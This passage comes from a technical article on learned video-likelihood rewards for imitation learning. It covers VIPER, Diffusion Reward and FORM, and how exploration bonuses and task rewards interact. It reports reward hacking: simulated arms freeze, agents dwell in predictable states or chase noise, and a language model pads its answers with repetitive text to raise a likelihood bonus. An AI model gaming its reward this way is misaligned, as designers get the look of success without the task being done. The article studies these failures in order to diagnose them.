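Fixed-length episodes are a simpler way to avoid the problem, as long as the camera keeps filming after the task is done and the expert videos also include frames from after completion.

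### Imperfect models and unskilled hands

The example assumes that the model predicts the finished state perfectly. A real model makes small errors, which add up over the frame. VIPER represents each RLBench frame with 256 codes. If the model gives each code a probability of 0.999 after the grasp, the reward for each frame is 256 × ln 0.999 = −0.26. That is lower than the −0.105 for hovering, so the agent would never grasp, however much time it had.

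Such errors are most likely where the recordings contain few examples, and recordings that stop soon after success contain few examples of success. Some events are also inherently hard to predict. Huang and colleagues saw their learned return drop at the end of two door-opening tasks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling how a door moves.

The example also assumes that the agent can hold perfectly still. A robot arm on a table usually can, but a running robot can't stop mid-stride, and an unsteady hand drifts. If one hovering step in ten produces an odd frame with a probability of 0.001, the average penalty for hovering rises from 0.105 to 0.79 per step. Hovering then scores higher than finishing only when two or fewer steps remain. This is another reason likelihood rewards work well for running and swimming.

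Lack of skill can also make hovering the better option. So far the agent could grasp whenever it chose to, but a beginner mostly fails. Suppose a failed attempt produces a frame with a probability of 0.001 and leaves the hand above the object. With the raw reward, γ = 0.99 and a success rate of 20% per attempt, trying until the grasp succeeds has an expected return of about −29, while hovering for ever has a return of −10.5. Trying becomes better than hovering only when about 45% of attempts succeed.

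Escontrela and colleagues warn that an agent trained only on a dense reward like theirs can settle early on a behaviour that is better only than similar ones. For a beginner, hovering is such a behaviour, and an agent that only hovers gets no practice at grasping.

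## What have these rewards been seen to pay for besides finishing the task?

Simulated robot arms have behaved much like the invented example of the hovering hand. When Escontrela and colleagues applied VIPER to the RLBench arm tasks at the full frame rate, the video model gave high likelihoods to videos in which nothing moved. The agents they trained on that reward rarely moved or touched anything.

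That observation is good evidence because it shows both what the reward favoured and what trained agents then did. Much of the other evidence comes from scoring recorded or edited videos, which shows what a reward favours but not whether an agent would find the behaviour or settle into it. Some of the remaining claims are supported by argument but not by experiment.

### Standing still

Escontrela and colleagues describe the motionless arms in a few sentences and don't say how many runs failed this way. They suspect two causes. RLBench sends commands to the arm at a high rate, and the arm accelerates slowly at the start of the demonstrations. Neighbouring frames are therefore almost identical, and a model trained on them learns to predict that the next frame will look like the last one.

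Compression probably makes this worse. VIPER's RLBench frames are 64 × 64 pixels, and the VQ-GAN turns each into a 16 × 16 grid of codes, or one code for every 4 × 4 pixels. If the arm moves by less than a pixel per frame, many of the codes may not change.

The remedy was to use only every fourth frame, both for training the video model and for computing the reward:

rₜ = ln p(xₜ | xₜ₋₄, xₜ₋₈, …)

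At a quarter of the frame rate, the arm travels about four times as far between the frames that the model compares, so a moving arm is easier to tell from a resting one. Escontrela and colleagues found that this helped, and their successful RLBench agents used it. The lower rate helps with slow movement but not with long pauses, because an expert who stops for several seconds looks just as still.

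In the DeepMind Control Suite, where likelihood rewards usually do well, Escontrela and colleagues replaced VideoGPT with a model based on BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"). This model predicts a list of features describing a coming frame instead of giving probabilities to the frame's codes. The reward was the negative of the prediction error. Agents trained on it also often ended up in a stationary pose, which received a high reward.

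The BYOL model was deterministic, so it made a single prediction of the future. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1 at the next step. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, and its error is 1 whichever value occurs. If the body stays still and the feature stays at +1, the model can predict it exactly. A reward based on a single prediction therefore penalises even a perfect imitation of an expert who might move either way, but not a frozen pose. The choice of video model can cause dwelling on tasks that otherwise suit the method.

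A related problem has come up in training video generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, trained a generator to show what a robot's commands would lead to. One of their rewards compared the generated frames with the features that a second model predicted from the same commands. They report that this reward tended to favour static, good-looking video, so they subtracted part of the reward that the video would have earned if the robot had received no commands:

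r = r(A) − λ r(A₀)

Here A is the actual sequence of commands, A₀ is a sequence of zeros, and λ was 0.8. A frozen video matches the prediction for A₀, so it now loses reward.

Without this correction, the error in the amount of motion rose from 0.310 to 0.328. Removing the part of the reward that focused on the robot's own body raised the error almost as much, to 0.326, so the motion figures alone don't establish that stillness was the main fault. No agent was acting in this experiment either, and the parallel with VIPER is loose.

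Two further claims about VIPER rest on argument alone. Escontrela and colleagues predict stationary behaviour without context frames by reasoning about a limiting case. In a brief review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues list reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted, as one of VIPER's problems, but they don't test this.

### Freezing, looping and shuffling expert videos

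In 2026, Li and colleagues tested several reward models on edited expert videos. They used 16 episodes from Bridge, a public collection of robot videos, and 16 from a second set of real-robot recordings. They duplicated frames, looped a segment, made the video drift backwards, or cut it into chunks and shuffled them, but every frame still came from an expert.

The table shows how much the average reward changed compared with the unedited video. Diffusion Reward is Huang and colleagues' conditional-entropy reward, and DiTaR is Li and colleagues' own method, which rewards a change in a score.

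| Edit | VIPER, Bridge | VIPER, real robot | Diffusion Reward, Bridge | Diffusion Reward, real robot | DiTaR, Bridge | DiTaR, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate frames | +7.0% | +5.3% | +0.9% | +6.8% | −21.1% | −26.4% |
| Looped segment | −1.7% | +0.7% | −0.6% | +7.4% | −3.5% | −1.0% |
| Backward drift | −0.5% | +0.6% | −1.1% | +7.0% | −2.4% | −1.6% |
| Shuffled chunks | −6.0% | −11.8% | −0.7% | −2.5% | −16.8% | −9.2% |

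Duplicating frames is the cleanest test for dwelling because it changes little else. Shuffling frames creates sudden jumps that no real robot could make, so a reward may fall because of the jumps rather than because the task has stopped advancing. Looping a segment causes the same problem where the segment restarts, and the robot keeps moving between restarts. A duplicated frame shows good work at the right point in the sequence, with only the change between frames missing. If the reward rises, the stillness is the likely reason.

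The rewards from VIPER and Diffusion Reward rose on both sets of videos, though Diffusion Reward's 0.9% rise on Bridge is too small to mean much with 16 episodes. An exact copy of a frame is easier to predict than a real pause, because a real camera adds slightly different noise to every frame. A robot that actually stood still might therefore gain less than these figures suggest, though it might gain as much in a simulator, which has no camera noise.

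The loop and backward-drift edits test the other form of dwelling, repeating a stage instead of freezing in it. VIPER's reward barely changed under either edit. This matters even without a rise, because an agent has little reason to stop going in circles if doing so barely lowers its reward per step. Diffusion Reward's reward rose by about 7% on the real-robot videos for both edits but fell slightly on Bridge, and the sample is too small to explain the difference.

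VIPER's reward does fall when events are out of order. In a separate test on Meta-World benchmark videos, it fell by 10.2% when Li and colleagues shuffled neighbouring frames and by 9.3% when they shuffled larger chunks. They also disturbed only the middle third of each video and scored how reliably the drop in reward appeared there, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. VIPER scored 0.96 for local shuffling and 0.91 for small shifts in timing. A model that predicts the next frame gives an impossible jump a low likelihood, but a halt is easy to predict.

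Shuffling hardly changed Diffusion Reward, with changes between −2.5% and +0.5% across the tests on all three sets of videos. The reward uses only two earlier frames and doesn't depend on which frame actually comes next, so when a video is cut into chunks and shuffled, its input is unusual only briefly after each cut.

Rewards designed to measure progress can fail here too. ReWiND is a model that uses video and a written instruction to estimate how far a task has advanced. Shuffling the chunks lowered its reward by 15.9% on Meta-World, as it should, but raised it by 19.1% on real-robot video.

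Li and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own, and the duplication test suits DiTaR particularly well because a reward for change should fall when nothing changes. The rises for VIPER are more convincing than the ranking of the methods, since they match what Escontrela and colleagues had already seen in their own agents. But nobody trained an agent on the edited videos, so we can't tell from a 7% higher reward for a frozen video whether an agent would freeze. That also depends on how much reward lies beyond the pause and how easily the agent can reach it.

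### Scoreboards, lost balls and camera angles

A likelihood reward depends on the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the agent's current behaviour. In the Atari game Pong, the screen shows the score. The experts in VIPER's recordings never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was always 0. Once a learning agent conceded a point, every frame from then on showed an opponent's score that had never appeared in the recordings used to train the video model.

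Escontrela and colleagues saw their Pong agents become more erratic as soon as the opponent had scored. They then masked the scoreboard when training the video model, and the agents generally became more stable and performed better. Since they compared trained agents with and without the mask, this is fairly direct evidence that an irrelevant part of the picture had disturbed the reward. The agent couldn't repair the damage by playing well, because the digit stayed on the screen after the lost point. (The scoreboard is also the part of the picture that shows most plainly who is winning, and yet the agents did better when the reward ignored it.)

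Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, had the reverse problem. Escontrela and colleagues note among VIPER's limitations, without giving measurements, that important objects such as the ball can disappear from the compressed frame if it has too few codes. The video model then receives the same codes whether the paddle is about to hit the ball or miss it. It can still reward the agent for moving the paddle as an expert would and respond to later consequences such as a missing brick, but it can't respond to the hit itself.

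Using more codes per frame helps preserve small objects, but processing the history then takes more compute. Sixteen frames take 1,024 codes at 64 codes per frame and 4,096 at 256. With fixed compute, a designer may have to choose between a model that can represent the ball and one that can use a longer history.

When the ball does survive compression, the likelihood can depend on it. Escontrela and colleagues mapped the probabilities of the codes back onto the picture to see where the model was uncertain. In a game played at random, the regions around the ball had lower likelihoods, because the model had been trained only on expert play and couldn't predict what happens after bad play.

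Changes to the camera and lighting can affect the reward far more than changes to the behaviour. Li and colleagues altered both in expert videos but left the robot's movements as they were, so a good reward should have stayed about the same. On Meta-World, VIPER's reward changed by 44.6% when they shifted the camera, 40.9% when they turned it by 8 degrees and 49.7% when they changed the lighting heavily. Diffusion Reward's changed by 42.8%, 44.7% and 39.3% under the same three changes. Shuffling the order of the task's stages changed VIPER's reward by only 9.3% on the same benchmark, about a fifth as much as the heavy lighting change.

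On real-robot video the changes were smaller but still large, at 10.2% to 29.5% for VIPER and 21.0% to 34.7% for Diffusion Reward. DiTaR did much better, with changes of at most 4.3%. But on Meta-World, turning the camera by 8 degrees still changed DiTaR's reward by 28.3%, even though the method was built to ignore the camera. Shuffling chunks lowered it by about as much, 28.9%.

The most dramatic figure comes from a single video of a robot pressing a button. When Li and colleagues zoomed in on it by a factor of 1.25, VIPER's average reward changed by 314.1%, compared with 33.5% for Diffusion Reward and 1.4% for DiTaR. One video is weak evidence, and a percentage change can be enormous when the original average is close to zero. VIPER's reward fell for most of the zoomed video while Diffusion Reward's rose, so the same change in the picture can move two learned rewards in opposite directions.

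An agent can choose to dwell by standing still, but it usually can't cause these shifts because it can't move the camera or dim the lights. A lighting difference that stays constant throughout training may be tolerable, as the changed agent colour mostly was for VIPER in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

An agent can exploit a reward based on appearance when its actions change the view. A camera on a robot's wrist turns with the arm, so a policy could in principle earn reward by pointing it at something familiar. With a fixed camera, the agent can move out of view, as Zhang and colleagues' Cartpole agent did by driving its cart off the screen.

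Translating the pictures before scoring them removes some of these differences. When Yang and colleagues converted real-robot frames into the style of a simulator, their translation network also removed cables and other hardware that the simulated videos didn't contain. This works only for differences the network has learned to remove.

### Familiar and predictable scenes

VIPER partly rewarded videos for resembling the particular expert recordings it was trained on, of which there were only 20 per task. Huang and colleagues compared its reward for those recordings with its reward for other expert videos, averaging over seven Meta-World tasks. Both sets showed optimal behaviour, but the reward was clearly lower for the new videos.

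Huang and colleagues then kept VIPER's video model but replaced the log-likelihood with conditional entropy. The new expert videos received nearly the best possible reward, and a diffusion model improved the result further. So the drop comes at least partly from log-likelihood itself, which penalises a frame for differing from the expected one even when the difference is harmless, such as a slightly different path to the same object. Huang and colleagues were also promoting a rival to VIPER, and they measured this on recordings, but the result fits the memorisation that Zhang and colleagues found.

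More recordings should reduce the penalty for unfamiliar but good behaviour. They can't remove the reward for predictability, because even a perfect model is uncertain in some situations, and an agent can still gain by staying in more predictable ones.

Escontrela and colleagues warned that this may happen with noisy demonstrations and unpredictable environments. The Cartpole agent is the closest observed case, though its expert videos weren't noisy. A direct test would add random pauses or detours to the demonstrations and see whether agents move towards the calmest parts of the task.

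The conditional-entropy reward explicitly rewards predictability. Huang and colleagues have some evidence that this is reasonable, because their diffusion model's predictions varied less when the behaviour in their videos was better. They had the model generate several continuations of the same video and measured how similar these were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.941 after expert behaviour, 0.901 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.829 when all of them were.

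That relationship holds for behaviour spoiled by random actions. A robot that stops at a familiar point isn't acting randomly, and the model may predict what comes next with high confidence. The 6.8% rise for duplicated frames on real-robot video suggests that this can happen, but the rise on Bridge was tiny, so it's unclear how common it is.

### Repetition in language models

Language models are a parallel case because they also assign a probability to each next item in a sequence. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer requests that came with a rule a program could check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. They rewarded the model mainly for obeying the rule. In one experiment, they added a bonus of up to 0.1 for answers to which a frozen copy of the original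 model assigned a high probability when given the request without the rule.

The average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which means the typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%. Meanwhile, the quality of the answers, graded by a stronger language model on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences dropping from 0.713 to 0.177. A repeated phrase, like a repeated frame, is easy to predict, and because the bonus used the average per token, adding predictable text could raise it.

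Rewarding only obedience to the rule had already reduced quality to 2.16, with short answers that barely addressed the request, so the bonus didn't cause the whole decline. Another pair of runs isolates the effect of likelihood better. In both, Yoon and colleagues gave a fixed bonus only to answers above a minimum likelihood. Quality was 3.51 without an upper limit and 4.01 when they also withheld all reward from answers more likely than the original model's normal reply to the request.

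## Why is an exploration bonus added, and what does it repair?

Yoon and colleagues improved their language model's answers by withholding reward from any that were too likely. VIPER instead guards against excessive predictability with an exploration bonus. Escontrela and colleagues arrive at this bonus by changing the agent's goal from finding the most likely video to distribution matching, which means producing videos as varied as the expert's and in the same proportions. The exact version of this goal would fix the hovering hand, but VIPER only partly fixes it because it uses a substitute that is easier to compute but works differently.

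### Matching the whole set of videos

Let p(X) be the probability that the video model gives to a video X, and q(X) the probability that the agent produces X with its current policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two distributions are apart:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(X) − ln p(X)],

where E_q is an average over the agent's videos. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It splits into two parts:

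KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[ln p(X)] − H(q), with H(q) = −E_q[ln q(X)].

The first part, the cross-entropy, is the expected undiscounted likelihood return with its sign reversed. H(q) is the entropy of the agent's videos. It is 0 if the agent always produces the same video, and it grows as the agent spreads its behaviour over more of them. To minimise the divergence, the agent therefore has to maximise the sum of its likelihood return and its entropy. By the chain rule, both split into one term per frame:

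ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + H(q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)).

Without the second term, the agent searches for the single likeliest video. With the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, an agent that always shows heads earns ln 0.6, or −0.51, per flip. One that shows heads 60% of the time earns −0.67 on average, so the first agent does better on likelihood alone. But the second agent's entropy of 0.67 per flip raises its total to 0, while the first agent has no entropy and stays at −0.51.

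The averages are taken over the agent's videos, not the expert's. Jaegle and colleagues use the same direction in FORM because reinforcement learning trains a policy on that policy's own behaviour. With this choice, leaving out some of the expert's behaviour adds little to the divergence. If experts pick up a bowl with the left hand half the time and the right hand the other half, an agent that always uses the left has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69, for the whole episode. Always including one frame to which the video model assigns a probability of one in a thousand would add 6.9.

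### The hovering hand with exact entropy

In the hovering example, where the expert stays with probability 0.9 and grasps with probability 0.1, let V be the highest total of reward and entropy that the agent can still collect while it hovers. If it stays with probability s, that total is

s (ln 0.9 + V) + (1 − s) ln 0.1 + H(s),

where H(s) is the entropy of the choice. Nothing follows the grasp term because the picture no longer changes after a grasp, so reward and entropy are both 0 from then on. By a standard result, the best s turns this sum into the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

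V = ln(0.9 eⱽ + 0.1).

The solution is V = 0, since ln(0.9 + 0.1) = ln 1 = 0. The best probability of staying is 0.9 eⱽ / (0.9 eⱽ + 0.1), which is 0.9, so the agent behaves exactly like the expert and grasps after 10 steps on average.

This holds for any number of remaining steps and any discount factor, because both affect only the value of the future, which is 0. With unlimited time and no discounting, the expert's behaviour scores −3.25 on the likelihood reward alone, below the −2.30 for grasping at once. The entropy of the expert's behaviour is +3.25, which exactly offsets its negative score.

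The entropy term also cancels the penalty for randomness the agent can't control. Suppose a background lamp is on or off with equal probability in each frame, both in the recordings and in the agent's video. The lamp lowers the likelihood reward by ln 2 per frame, so an agent trained on likelihood alone gets more reward by keeping it out of view. The entropy term adds that ln 2 back. An exact entropy term would therefore remove the preference for predictable scenes that Escontrela and colleagues list among VIPER's limitations.

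Even a perfect imitator would fail 12% of the time, because 12% of the experts never grasp within a 20-step episode. An agent that hovers in every episode has a divergence of −ln 0.12, or 2.1, a mild penalty. If the agent's grasps look clumsy enough to incur a larger penalty, the best policy again hovers in most episodes.

### Novelty in place of entropy

Rewarding the exact entropy would require q, the probability of the agent's own video, which changes whenever the policy does. Escontrela and colleagues instead use existing novelty bonuses, RND for agents trained with the DrQ algorithm and Plan2Explore for those trained with DreamerV3.

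Plan2Explore's bonus is the variance of the predictions that K small networks make for the features of the next image:

D = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. VIPER uses ten networks. For a simple case, suppose three networks predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a feature in an unfamiliar situation. The bonus is 0.09. After training on that situation, they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the bonus would drop to 0.0001.

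Sekar and colleagues show that this disagreement approximates information gain, which is how much the agent would learn about its environment from the next image. Information gain is the total uncertainty about the next image minus the part that learning can't remove. The networks also receive the agent's action as input, so the bonus doesn't count uncertainty about which action the agent will choose.

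Entropy does count that uncertainty. An agent that has hovered and grasped many times knows what each action leads to, so Plan2Explore gives it almost no bonus for either action. The exact entropy term would still add 0.325 each time the agent chose between them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, no matter how often it had done so before.

This difference matters when the likelihood reward favours hovering. With γ = 0.9, hovering for ever is worth −1.05 and grasping at once is worth −2.30. If hovering is already familiar and earns no bonus, grasping is better only while its bonus exceeds about 1.25. Suppose the bonus starts at 5 and is divided by the square root of the number of grasps, a common rule for count-based bonuses. By the 16th grasp it has fallen to 1.25. After that, hovering is better again, even though the agent now knows how to grasp.

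The weight β also loses its natural value. Log-likelihood and entropy have the same units, and the KL divergence sets the weight at 1. The variance of image features has different units, so its weight has to be found by trial and error. Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns, because its raw size varies greatly between environments and during training. Huang and colleagues give their RND bonus a weight of 0.95.

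### Spreading behaviour and discovering later stages

An exploration bonus is meant to keep a skilled agent's behaviour as varied as the expert's, which requires a bonus that lasts. It is also meant to help an unskilled agent reach later stages of the task for the first time. A bonus that fades can do that if the agent learns quickly enough.

With γ = 0.99 and a 20% success rate per attempt, a beginner at grasping earns more reward by hovering than by trying, because the video model assigns failed attempts such a low likelihood. A bonus of about 3.8 per attempt would make it worthwhile to keep trying. At a 30% success rate, a bonus of 2.3 is enough, and above about 45% the agent needs none. If its skill grows faster than the novelty bonus shrinks, the likelihood reward can take over.

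Exact entropy would help this beginner less than a strong version of the novelty bonus that replaces it. With the same numbers, the best policy under the entropy term attempts a grasp on only about 2% of steps, or four or five times in a 200-step episode. That is more practice than under the likelihood reward alone, which produces none, but far less than a strong novelty bonus would produce.

Evidence from outside video imitation supports the idea that an exploration bonus helps agents discover new parts of their environment. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the RND bonus and no game score, and the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. When agents also received the score, adding RND raised their average from 2,497 to 8,152. In Pitfall!, agents found no positive rewards with or without RND.

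*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports similar contrasts with two other novelty bonuses. On MysteryPath, agents never sustained success without a bonus and did so reliably with one. On MemoryS13, where agents have to find a cue and remember it, the bonus cut the steps one type of agent needed from 12.6 million to 0.7 million. Agents without memory rose only to the 50% success rate that guessing gives, because the bonus can lead them to the cue but can't help them remember it. On TinyReproduce, the bonus made no difference.

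In Montezuma's Revenge, the game score can keep an agent on a good route after the route is no longer novel. VIPER has only the likelihood reward to do this, and that reward may favour an earlier stage of the task.

Burda and colleagues found that the RND novelty bonus handles short-term exploration decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors and give up easier rewards along the way. The bonus for saving keys was too small, so the agent rarely saved them.

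The bonus can itself cause dwelling. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience.

### Bonuses that lead agents to noise

The best-known failure of exploration bonuses is the noisy television. An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can watch static forever, because no amount of training makes the next picture predictable. Burda and colleagues observed a real case in Montezuma's Revenge. They had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near the edge of a room the agent couldn't know whether one more step would take it into the next room. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation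 ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400, far below RND's 8,152.

RND avoids this trap because the current picture fully determines the fixed network's output. But when the picture itself is random, as with static, every frame is new, so the second network has never trained on it and makes a large error. In Plan2Explore, with enough data, all the networks learn to predict the average of the possible next images, so their disagreement falls to zero even for noise. Until then, noise can still attract the agent.

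In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much this reduces exploration in MountainCar, a simple car simulation. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of bins that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
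|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

Hou and colleagues' own bonus, learning progress, rewards the drop in prediction error from one version of a model to the next. Static earns no bonus in the long run because the error on it doesn't drop. In a related method, *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate how much error will remain after all possible learning, and subtract this estimate from the current error. In a small grid world with learnable and random transitions, their agent learned a more accurate world model than agents with RND, visit counts or raw prediction error.

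An agent can spend extra time on noise and still succeed at its task almost as often. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as much of each episode in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a goal. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent.

Better training wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because under some bonuses watching noise is part of the optimal behaviour. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark, or keep the display running. The display shows random digits and colours by a rule that the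 agent already knows. Under a bonus for surprising observations, every optimal policy keeps the display running instead of finding out about the alarm, whatever the discount factor. A count-based bonus gives the same result over any period of at least 64 steps.

Viteri and colleagues also examine the entropy of the states an agent visits. In a second example with three states, every policy that maximises this entropy goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. So entropy as the only reward is no safer than novelty. In the KL divergence, the likelihood term balances the entropy, as with the lamp.

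A novelty bonus has no such exact balance, but VIPER's likelihood reward still offers some protection. If static never appears in the expert videos, the video model should give it a very low likelihood, so the agent would receive a very low reward for watching it. Noise that does appear in the videos, such as moving water, is riskier because the agent is penalized less for watching it.

### Removing the bonus

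Escontrela and colleagues varied β, the weight on the exploration bonus, in DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with Plan2Explore as the bonus. Without the bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed. Performance improved as β increased, and they recommend weighting the two rewards equally.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with XIPER on three Color Suite tasks and got more mixed results. Setting β to 0 improved performance on some tasks but badly hurt it on others, including Cheetah-run. Setting β to 1 gave the most consistent results.

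The two findings are compatible, because an improvement across a group of tasks can hide a few that get worse. Some tasks probably don't need the bonus. An agent that starts in or near the goal state, as when balancing an upright pole, has little to discover, and a reward for novelty can pull it away from steady, correct behaviour. An agent learning to run has more to discover, because it has to get past many ways of sliding or stumbling forward before it finds a proper gait.

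Neither test separates the two effects of the bonus, because removing it for the whole run removes both. Turning it off only after the agent has become skilled would be more informative. If performance then held up, the bonus had mainly helped with discovery, but if the agent slipped back into an earlier stage, the bonus had been preventing that.

The bonus doesn't reliably prevent dwelling, either. At the full frame rate, the robot arms rarely moved, even though they presumably received the bonus, which is part of VIPER's standard reward.

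### Subtracting the agent's own likelihood

FORM, which Jaegle and colleagues published two years before VIPER, keeps the entropy term instead of replacing it. Its reward is ln p_expert − ln p_agent, where p_expert and p_agent are the probabilities of the agent's next observation under a model of the expert and a model of the agent.

The average of −ln p_agent over the agent's behaviour is the entropy of its next observation. If both models are accurate, the expected sum of these rewards is the negative KL divergence, so maximising it minimises the divergence.

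Jaegle and colleagues train the expert model first, then freeze it. The agent's model keeps training alongside the policy, on episodes from the replay buffer. When the agent makes a transition more often, its model gives that transition a higher probability, and the reward for it falls. The table shows this for the hovering hand.

| How often the agent grasps | Reward for staying | Reward for grasping |
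|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | −0.10 | +2.30 |
| 10% of steps | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of steps | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 90% of steps | +2.20 | −2.20 |

With the exploration bonus, an agent that almost always hovers earns +2.30 for a grasp, instead of the −2.30 it would get from the likelihood reward alone. If it grasps too often, hovering earns more. The two actions earn the same reward only when the agent grasps as often as the expert does.

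A novelty bonus keeps shrinking because it depends on how often the agent has ever done something, whereas FORM's second term depends on how often the agent does it now and rises again if the agent stops. In practice, the term reacts with some delay because the replay buffer also contains older behaviour. The agent also has to make a grasp before it can be rewarded for one, so FORM is better suited to spreading behaviour than to discovering new stages.

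The model in FORM's second term is trained only to predict the agent accurately. FORM may look like adversarial imitation because this model changes with the agent, but the model's training objective does not favor poor performance by the agent. An adversarial classifier, by contrast, scores better when it can distinguish the agent from the expert.

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with 1,000 expert episodes per task and three runs each. FORM often came close to the expert, scoring 978 against 983 on making a two-legged walker walk and 691 against 737 on making a humanoid run. On Cheetah-run it scored 828, while the expert scored 931 and a carefully regularised adversarial method scored 921. Without regularisation, the adversarial method failed completely on the humanoid tasks.

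FORM did better than the adversarial methods when the observations contained irrelevant information. Jaegle and colleagues added eight random on-off values to each observation and kept them constant within an episode. The expert data contained only a limited number of these patterns, while the agent could encounter any of them. With just ten patterns in the expert data, FORM maintained its performance, but the regularised adversarial method's performance dropped significantly. Both of FORM's models can easily predict that a constant value will stay the same, so it should have little effect on the difference between them.

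These results show that the full reward works, but they compare it with other imitation methods, so they don't isolate the benefit of the second term. Most of the tasks are also ongoing motions, which give agents trained on likelihood alone less opportunity to dwell. A fairer test for dwelling would compare agents trained with and without the second term on a robot-arm task that has a clear end.

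*Imitation with Neural Density Models* (2020) keeps an entropy term in another way. Its reward estimates how densely the expert's data cover each combination of state and action, and the agent also maximises a lower bound on the entropy of its own visits to these combinations. The method learned benchmark control tasks from few demonstrations, but it needs the expert's actions, which video doesn't include.

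FORM doesn't need actions, but Jaegle and colleagues didn't test it on images, which they expected to require larger, more complex models and to bring further difficulties. Using FORM with a reward like VIPER's would require training a second video model throughout the agent's learning, while RND needs only a small network and Plan2Explore a handful of them. Jaegle and colleagues also found that the expert model's training likelihood poorly predicted how well the agent would later imitate, so they had to train an agent to evaluate the model.

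## Why is a sparse task reward added, and does the likelihood term still help beside it?

A novelty bonus encourages a hovering agent to grasp, but only while grasping is new. A sparse task reward doesn't fade, because the agent receives 1 from the environment every time it completes the task. Huang and colleagues added this reward to Diffusion Reward in 2023, arguing that an agent without any feedback from the environment can get stuck on complex tasks. VIPER and XIPER don't use a task reward, though the goal in most of their tasks is an ongoing motion.

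When the environment gives a sparse reward for success, that reward defines the task. The likelihood term then only has to help the agent reach its first successes sooner, and experimental results are mixed on whether it does.

### How Diffusion Reward works

Like VIPER, Diffusion Reward starts with a VQ-GAN, which here turns each 64 × 64 image into 64 codes. Huang and colleagues then train a video diffusion model. They replace some or nearly all of a frame's codes with random ones, and the model learns to restore the originals, given the two previous frames. To predict the next frame, the trained model starts with 64 random codes and cleans them up in ten steps. Different starting codes can lead to different frames.

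The reward depends on how much these predictions vary. It is the negative of the conditional entropy,

−H(p(· | c)) = E[ln p(z | c)],

where c stands for the last two frames and z is a next frame that the model itself has generated. The agent's own new frame doesn't count until one step later, when it becomes part of c.

The probability p(z | c) is hard to compute for a diffusion model, because many different clean-up paths can end in the same frame. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound instead:

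ln p(z⁰ | c) ≥ E_q[ln p(z⁰, …, zᵀ | c) − ln q(z¹, …, zᵀ | z⁰, c)]

Here z⁰ is the clean frame, zᵀ is pure noise, and the frames in between are partly noisy. The model's denoising process gives p, and the fixed process that adds noise gives q. At every step of an episode, the program generates M frames, evaluates this expression for each and averages the results.

Huang and colleagues set M to 1, which makes the reward noisy. In the hovering example, a single prediction scores −0.105 nine times out of ten and −2.303 otherwise. The average is the correct −0.325, but the standard deviation is 0.66, about twice the size of the average.

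The noise was useful. Agents did worse when Huang and colleagues removed the randomness from the sampling, and with four predictions per step, learning stalled for a while partway through. They suspect that a steadier reward makes the agent settle too early on what it already knows. Using a single prediction is also faster, running at 86 frames per second on one graphics card compared with 46 for four predictions.

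The program then standardises the entropy reward, so an expert's average step earns 0. The full reward is

r = (1 − α) × entropy reward + α × RND bonus + β × success,

with α = 0.95 and β = 1 on nearly all tasks. A step that is one standard deviation more predictable than the expert's average therefore adds 0.05, while success adds 1. (An α of 0.95 doesn't mean that novelty makes up 95% of the reward, because the RND bonus has its own scale.)

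### A score for predictability

The entropy term doesn't measure whether the agent completes the task. The model's input is two frames, with no instruction, goal image or record of how the episode ended. The input doesn't identify the task either, because Huang and colleagues pooled the expert videos of several tasks without labelling them. They used 20 videos, averaging about 36 frames each, for each of seven Meta-World tasks, and 50 videos for each of three tasks from Adroit, a benchmark with a simulated humanlike hand.

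In two of the Meta-World tasks, Reach and Door Close, a coloured dot marks the target, and the model sometimes predicts the dot wrongly. Huang and colleagues think this may explain why agents made slow progress at first on those tasks.

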